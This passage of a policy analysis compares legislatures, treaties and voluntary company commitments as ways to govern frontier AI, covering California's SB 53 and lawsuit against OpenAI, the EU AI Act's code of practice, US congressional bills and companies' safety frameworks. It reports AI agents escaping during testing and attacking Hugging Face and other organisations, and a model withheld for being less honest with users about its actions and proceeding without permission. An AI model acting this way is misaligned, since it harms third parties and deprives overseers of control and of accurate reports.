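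Landemore and Tang can answer that members, such as a shopkeeper from Chengdu or a nurse from Ohio, don't need to speak for their governments, and that both governments might find it easier to accept a text neither had written. But both would have to regard the assembly as fair, and the American government already rejects global governance of AI outright. Organisers could recruit Chinese people who live abroad, but these members would be a poor sample of China and would give Beijing grounds to call the assembly a foreign project. An assembly limited to willing countries would be much easier to hold. Its members could tell their own governments how much risk to accept, but they could not assure Washington that a laboratory in Beijing had slowed down.

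## The case for legislatures and treaty conferences

A citizens' assembly can tell its government how much risk people will accept, but companies don't have to act on the answer until it becomes law. Supporters of legislatures and treaty conferences see the other forums as providing what lawmakers can use to create legal duties. Summits produce wording that companies have already accepted, and assemblies and campaigns produce political pressure.

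A law also binds companies that promised nothing. Google and Meta could decline the Paris Call in November 2026 and change nothing, but they must obey the statutes of any market where they sell their products. Law also gives officials the power to demand information that a summit host can only request. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued the company in November, and its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

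### From a voluntary framework to a legal duty

Sixteen companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. That September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models liable for catastrophic harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the state bills that followed shifted from liability towards transparency. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill all required major developers to publish their plans for assessing risks, reducing them and keeping models secure. The largest companies had already publicly accepted this duty, which made it harder for them to call it unworkable.

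California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | The same |
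| Serious incidents | Report to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report to the state within 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

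SB 53 also requires a report on each new frontier model, protects employees who warn of catastrophic danger, and forbids materially false statements about such danger. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) gives endangering 50 lives or causing $1 billion in damage as examples of what counts as catastrophic.

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, and the same phrase appears in the *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill of July 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation and international meetings have turned away from safety.

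However, neither state law includes the Seoul promise to stop developing a model whose risks stay above the company's threshold. California can hold a company to a stopping rule only if the company puts one in its framework. The company can then change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A careful lawyer would advise replacing "we will pause" with "we will consider pausing", because only the first creates much legal risk. The penalties are also small, with a maximum of $1 million per fine. That is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, which SB 53 defines as more than $500 million.

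### California's suit against OpenAI

The first big enforcement case over the summer's break-ins relies mainly on much older law. Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, in what Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes as the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, violating the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also alleges that unsafe testing created a public nuisance.

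SB 53 could still matter to the case because a plaintiff can use the Unfair Competition Law to sue over a breach of another statute. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, failing to follow them would also breach SB 53.

The new law's reporting rules fit the break-in less well. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, before an event counts as a critical safety incident. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is hurt. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days without injuring anyone, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report the attack as a loss of control. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would close this gap by counting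 any loss of control.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, but it could count another way, such as by the number of customers misled. The orders the state is seeking could cost far more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the claims.

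Even at this stage, the case supports the argument for law. OpenAI's assurances about secure testing were voluntary, and the company now has to defend them in court.

### Europe's Act and the code that fills it in

The European Union put the duties into law first, then asked outsiders to help with the details. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models that pose "systemic risk", a category defined largely by a computing-power threshold. These providers must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

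"Assess and reduce" leaves much open. In the terms of Abbott and colleagues, the Act has high obligation and delegation but low precision, so legislators provided for a code of practice to supply the detail. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the drafting in September 2024, including AI companies, academics, charities, copyright holders and national officials. They worked in four groups under 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio. The chairs wrote the text, and the participants commented on successive drafts. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

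Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, reported in 2025 that model providers got dedicated workshops with the chairs, while most other participants were limited to written comments and brief interventions. There was a reason to hear the providers separately, since they knew which tests were practical, but they were also the companies that the code would constrain. Outside the process, the American government wrote to the Commission opposing the draft, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in applying important parts of the Act. The Commission went ahead with the rules for general-purpose AI on schedule.

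The code's safety chapter goes well beyond the Seoul commitments. A signatory that plans to release a more capable model in Europe must have a framework stating in advance what level of risk it will accept, and must give the Commission's AI Office a copy. The company tests the model for four risks: loss of human control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It normally also has to bring in independent evaluators. It then sends the AI Office a report justifying the release. If something goes wrong afterwards, it has between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. As in Seoul, the company sets its own limits, but now a regulator can read its reasoning and challenge it.

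Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, objecting to legal uncertainty and to measures that went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

Article 55 still binds Meta even though it refused to sign the code. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, and the Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories do so. A company that has not signed must prove compliance in some other way and can expect more questions. The Commission may also consider a company's adherence to the code when setting a fine. Refusing to sign therefore has greater consequences for a company than declining a summit text would.

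Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, examine models, restrict their sale and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with sales below €500 million, so a small developer with a dangerous model can still face a substantial fine.

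The Commission may first use these powers against OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, but might wait until January. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during tests. The Commission sent both companies questions in October and received their answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It has publicly confirmed only that it is studying the replies, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes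 loom*.

The Act may not cover the attacks, because both companies were testing when they happened and it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered such conduct at all. The Commission's best answer is Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission loses that argument, Europe's most binding rules will not apply to the stage at which the summer's attacks took place.

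### Treaties, with and without the reluctant

National law applies only within a country's borders or, at most, to companies that sell into its market. A treaty can reach further, but it binds only the governments that join it, so its negotiators are as tempted as summit hosts to weaken the terms to get more signatures.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed. The treaty commits its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its obligations apply fully to public authorities, but each government may choose whether to apply them to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" instead, so a party can leave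 its AI developers largely to existing national policy. The treaty also exempts national security and most research on systems not yet available for use.

Five signatories, including three members of the Council of Europe, have to ratify the treaty before it takes effect, and it was still not in force at the end of 2025. Once it does take effect, parties will report to a conference of other parties, and no new court will hear complaints against them. The negotiations also became less open. Euractiv reported in January 2023 that, at the request of the United States, the drafting had moved to a group restricted to governments that might join. Charities could still comment in the plenary sessions. The result suggests that a treaty conference can have the same faults as a summit, with private drafting and a text weakened to satisfy the most reluctant participant.

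Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, have moved even more slowly. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. The military powers with the most advanced systems have had little reason to hurry. On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. Governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

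Campaigners against landmines met the same obstacle in the same forum and secured a ban outside it. A review conference of the 1980 convention ended in May 1996 with new restrictions on mines but no ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments that wanted a ban to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign one. Austria supplied a draft, and the final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997. Unusually, delegates could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote, so no government had a veto, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines could attend and speak. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and left when the others refused. In December, 122 governments signed a complete ban.

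Countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty 14 months after Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, called for it, whereas 13 years of talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty. The parties have since destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. However, the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all announced that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. A binding treaty usually lets its parties withdraw, and they are most likely to do so when their commitments become harder to keep.

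The method used to ban landmines suits frontier AI less well. Dozens of countries owned, made or had laid mines, so a ban without the great powers still removed a large share of the danger. A frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would miss most of the leading developers. A group of willing governments could still control access to their own markets, as the EU does, or agree on rules that other countries could adopt later.

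### The three bills before Congress

American federal law would matter more than any treaty now under discussion, because most of the leading developers are American. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

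| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
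| Approach to release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | A developer needs approval before each release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
| Most distinctive feature | The least prescriptive of the three | A full licensing system | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for harm to third parties |

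The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, shows how a statute can settle who qualifies as an auditor, a question the White House accord leaves open. Under the bill, a federal official would license the verification organisations that assess the largest developers. An organisation would have to prove its independence from the industry, and it could lose its licence if it passed models that proved not to be safe enough. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

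That bill also defines what risk is acceptable, a question that supporters of citizens' assemblies want the public to decide. It treats a model's risk as acceptable if the anticipated benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. Officials would approve the methods for making that judgment, and licensed private organisations would apply them. An assembly's recommendation could guide both groups if the regulations included it.

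SAFE is the strongest of the three. It would let the regulator require companies to stay within limits on capability growth, or on the computing power and other resources used in development. Hashim and colleagues point out that such limits could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. The liability rule would probably help a victim like Hugging Face most, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

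Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and permanently ban "superintelligence". A separate bipartisan bill in Congress would do less, requiring developers to maintain a way to shut their systems down.

### Can legislatures keep up?

Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, said the Senate moved like a glacier compared with the torrent of AI risks coming towards it, according to Omni's *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA*. The European Union has not been much faster. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose AI halfway through the legislative process. The Commission first gained the power to fine a frontier developer more than five years after its proposal.

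The American bills have moved unevenly. *Congress moves at tech pace* praised the seven weeks it took to turn a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, into the original FRONTIER Act. But in mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 bills carrying most of the wider package had passed a House committee in July and that none had reached the floor. SAFE's emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed SAFE in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028, well after the Manchester summit that Burnham has already called too late.

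State legislatures may be faster. Governor Newsom has recommended giving California new powers to order a model's shutdown in an emergency, keep major companies under continuous independent evaluation and cap the computing power they devote to AI research done by AI. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state is the government best placed to act in time. Its legislature returns on 7 December, Democrats hold more than two-thirds of both chambers, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. The companies also can't easily move thousands of researchers elsewhere within months. Wiblin thinks a court challenge is a bigger danger to the plan than Congress. The proposals are not law, though, and Newsom is about to leave office.

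Delay comes partly from checks that summits lack. A summit can agree on a text in two days because nobody has to defend the reasoning in court. Regulators in the United States usually have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and give reasons for the final version. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that this procedure helps keep companies from capturing a regulator that keeps revising its own standards.

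### Who writes the bills

Companies lobby legislatures at least as hard as they lobby summits, and they have more at stake there. In June 2026, OpenAI published a plan for "reverse federalism", under which Congress would copy the main duties in the state laws and bar states from regulating the same risks. Uniform rules are a reasonable aim. The Foundation for American Innovation defended the original FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures while leaving states free to regulate most uses of AI.

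Khan warns that Congress could override the state laws immediately, while the federal tests and trained auditors meant to replace them might take years to develop, leaving companies accountable to nobody in the meantime. OpenAI's plan included a compulsory federal evaluation before a model's release, but the evaluator could not block the release, and the developer could proceed if the evaluator missed its deadline. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) similarly called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law.

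Anthropic's proposals have varied more, and lawmakers who relied on the company for their text would have got a different law in June, October and November. In June it suggested a system like the one for aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. In October Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they already were. Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* that Dario Amodei published an outline on 30 November. The outline again included government power to block unsafe models, and added a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model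 could help build its successor.

Lobbying can weaken a bill even after legislators pass it, as happened with New York's RAISE Act. The version passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Technology companies campaigned against it, and Governor Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and brought the rest closer to California's law.

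California's lawsuit against OpenAI counts against the view that the industry has bought its regulators, because the state sued despite benefiting from investment in AI. AI-related companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital there in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An elected attorney general can gain votes by taking on an unpopular company, but a summit host that needs the company's signature lacks that incentive.

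### Deadlock in Washington

A law binds more firmly than a promise, but a higher legislature can override it. Congress has so far come closer to blocking AI laws than to passing them. In May 2025 its leaders considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate later removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. That autumn, 36 state attorneys general protested in a letter against another attempt, through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. If either attempt had succeeded, SB 53 might have been unenforceable almost as soon as it took effect.

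The November elections improved the prospects for new rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to vote with the Democrats. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, so about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join every Democrat. Only one Republican has put her name to any of the three bills.

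Democrats also have to agree among themselves. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) described many rival proposals in October, each presented as the way forward. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

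## Do companies keep the promises they make at summits?

Most of companies' promises about frontier AI are still voluntary. Defenders of summits and industry accords expect those promises to change how companies behave, while supporters of legislation expect companies to drop them once they become expensive. Companies have been making such promises to governments since 2023, so there is now a record to check both expectations against.

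### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on whether they had kept the commitments.

The commitments did not define what would count as keeping them, so the researchers split them into 30 narrower indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They used only evidence that each company had published itself by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately gave each company a one or a zero on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. For example, only Google and Inflection earned the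 point for "empowering trust and safety teams", which required a company to name such a team and show that it had enough resources or authority to deal with risks.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple bottom with 13%. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies with no audio or image models got full marks |
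| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google met all four indicators |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming) | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
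| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand the technology |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

Wang and colleagues list Palantir in their summary among the 11 companies that scored zero on model weights, but give it full marks in their detailed scores. Using the detailed score raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero, which is still the worst result of the eight.

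The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, took the top six places. The lowest-scoring members, Amazon and Meta, had 67%, while every other company scored below 60%. Members averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. Membership itself helped companies earn a point for joining a forum that shares information on risks, but that is one point in 30, so it explains little of the gap. Members are also mostly very large companies with staff to write safety documents, and the Forum publishes technical reports on how to meet voluntary commitments.

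### What a score based on disclosure can show

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that kept its promise but published nothing would still score zero. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reasons not to describe how they protect their model weights, although each of the three indicators on weight security was met by at least one company, so some disclosure is evidently possible. Public documents can miss tests that a company has run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that did not make the White House commitments, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without releasing the results, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

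Some of the zeros may be even less informative. Several of the 16 companies largely do not develop models, and Wang and colleagues concede that asking them for stronger security around model weights makes little sense. Such a company could score zero on weight security even though it had few weights to protect, and could get full marks for watermarking without generating any images.

A point doesn't prove good conduct either, because the evidence for it comes from the company. The researchers did reject some claims. For example, Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, and they gave it no credit for this because they wanted sharing beyond public disclosure. But they could not check from inside a company whether it did what its documents described.

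The scores are still good evidence that, more than a year after most of the companies signed, an outsider could confirm roughly half of what they had promised. That is a poor result for commitments meant to earn public trust. The scores do not measure whether signing changed any company's behavior.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The main Seoul promise is easier to check because it required companies to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. The UK and South Korean governments later added 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia to the original 16 companies, bringing the total to 20.

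METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has kept a public list of the results.

| When | Published | Partial | Nothing published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after the February 2025 deadline | 11, including a draft from xAI | IBM, Samsung | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Nvidia, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Late 2025 | 12 | IBM, Samsung | The same, except Nvidia |

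The first row comes from an early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* and the second from a later one. By late 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not published what they promised if IBM and Samsung count as failures, and six if they don't. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. In the same period, METR recorded that xAI had replaced its draft and Nvidia had published a framework, so two companies delivered late.

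Little seems to have changed since. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, still counted 12 companies with frameworks in early 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine developers and evidence up to 3 June, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none. The institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reports that Mistral's leaders play down frontier risk and that Z.ai defers to government guidance. France accepted further safety promises from Mistral when the company signed the Paris Call that November, although it had been at least 16 months late in meeting its earlier ones.

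### Publishing a framework and following it

A company can publish a framework on time and still ignore it, or word it so loosely that it can hardly be broken. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the companies around the deadline and gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts also gave Anthropic's framework a B-, with a C+ for OpenAI's, a C for Google DeepMind's, a C- for Meta's and a D for xAI's.

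The panel's criticisms explain why outsiders find it hard to tell whether companies follow these documents. Few of the thresholds are numerical, and without a number nobody can say in advance which test result would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. xAI has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, so it could release a model that breaches one without breaking its own rules.

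Evidence on implementation comes mostly from the companies themselves. The institute lists Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented" based on Anthropic's own answer to a survey. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work on it. This left the risks of internal use largely unexamined.

The Hugging Face break-in exposed a weakness in rules that depend on a company's estimate of what its own model can do. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that it had underestimated the model's abilities. A company that makes this mistake can fail to apply a safeguard without deciding to break a promise.

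### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The best-documented retreat from a promise is by Anthropic, the company with the best marks. In September 2023 it published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

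In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One recommendation, for certain high-risk cases, is security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make such promises "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

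Anthropic's second reason was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, since that finding could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. This matters when counting kept promises, because a developer could build a perfect record of compliance by never concluding that the rule applied.

Observers disagree about whether this broke a promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did. Williams and Freund are more forgiving, noting that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The policy's second version, which took effect five months after Seoul, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold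 without equivalent safeguards. The pause had therefore been conditional for some time, though Anthropic did not correct people who thought otherwise.

In exchange, the company now publishes a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some that only its staff use. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". It did not lower any safeguard already in place. Williams and Freund conclude that an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep.

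They may be right about honesty, but the Seoul text's promise to stop made no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic did publish its reasons at length, as the text required of any company that changed its approach, but it gave up the most demanding promise it had made.

Three other leading Seoul signatories have done much the same with less explanation. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its policy, and Meta has weakened its own.

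### OpenAI's costly August

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is harder to classify. In August it announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. It had just found that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI said that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. That is plausible after nearly three years of rapid change, but OpenAI can't expect outsiders to take the explanation on trust when it announced the rewrite just as the framework could restrict one of its models.

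OpenAI also made sacrifices that a company interested only in appearances could have avoided. Constantin reports that it paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable models, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power they need.

A month or so later OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reported that an OpenAI executive had cited this to British MPs as evidence that "we are not racing to the bottom". In tests the model had been less honest with users about what it had done, and had pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. But customers also dislike those faults. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* notes that Sam Altman described the decision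 as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also already had GPT-6 Astra, less than a month old, on sale. Withholding the new model was the right decision, but OpenAI might have made it even if it had never promised anything.

### Reputation or selection?

The argument for voluntary promises is that companies want to protect their reputations. A company that breaks a public promise gives journalists, employees, customers and regulators something specific to complain about. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's old promise worked this way, because releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. If so, a summit can change how companies behave even if it can't punish them.

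*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the classic paper by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, argues that states may comply with treaties because they agreed to little more than they would have done anyway. It was a reply to scholars who had concluded that enforcement was unnecessary because states mostly obey treaties without it. The paper focuses on an agreement's depth, meaning how far it moves the parties from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements create more temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

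Imagine 20 AI companies, ten of which already test their models for dangerous abilities before release. The host of a summit asks all 20 to promise to do so. The ten that already test sign at once, because they don't have to change anything. Two others sign, and one of them starts testing. A year later, 11 of the 12 signatories are testing their models, and none of the eight companies that didn't sign are. The host can report 92% compliance, but the promise led only one company to start testing. Now suppose the host of another summit asks the same 20 companies to delay any model that fails its tests, which none of them does now.

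| | Promise to test | Promise to delay |
|---|---|---|
| Already doing it | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sign | 12 | 6 |
| Keep the promise | 11 (92%) | 3 (50%) |
| Changed by the promise | 1 | 3 |

Companies have a much worse record of keeping the promise to delay, but that promise has three times the effect. The companies that find a promise easiest to keep are the most likely to sign it, which statisticians call selection. Comparing signatories with other companies therefore attributes to the promise differences that existed before they signed.

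The White House scores, like the promise to test, seem to reflect at least partly what suited the companies' business anyway. Companies in the first group of signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the second. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them.

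The retreat from pausing fits the sceptical reading even better. Anthropic left the promise in place while it required little sacrifice, and withdrew it before having to keep it. In its policy, Anthropic says the situation in which a responsible developer pauses alone and falls behind "has not yet arisen".

But the sceptics can't easily explain why several companies published their frameworks in the week of the Seoul deadline. Seoul probably deserves some credit for those frameworks, though not for the existence of Anthropic's and OpenAI's, which date from 2023. There is also some evidence that a company spent money to keep a promise. Anthropic's old policy required stronger protections, including filters on dangerous requests and tighter security, once its models came close to helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of the policy, has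 stressed how much effort those protections took. He is an interested witness, and Anthropic made the promise before anyone at a summit asked for it, but the protections remain in place.

Voluntary promises seem to get companies to write and publish things, and sometimes to build safeguards they can afford. This record contains no clear case of a promise making a company stop when its rivals did not. Improvements since late 2025 are poor evidence of whether promises work, because laws in California and Europe began to require frameworks, and companies may have been preparing to comply.

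### Evidence that would settle it

A fair test would require the host of a summit to record what each company was already doing before it signed. The host could later measure how much companies had changed, not merely how many were keeping the promise. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they have done about it and whether they would have done it anyway. They also want commitments precise enough that people can agree on what would count as keeping them. Anthropic already has a web page that matches each of its commitments to what it has done, and other companies could easily do the same.

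The US government's 2026 testing scheme makes it impossible to compare companies' promises with their conduct. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say whether a company took part.

The promise also has to require some sacrifice from the company. Hiring an auditor, as the signatories of the White House accord promised to do, is a trivial expense for a company the size of Google. It would be more informative if an auditor found a serious fault the week before a launch and the company postponed it. Outsiders would need enough access to confirm that the fault was real and that the company did not delay for commercial reasons.

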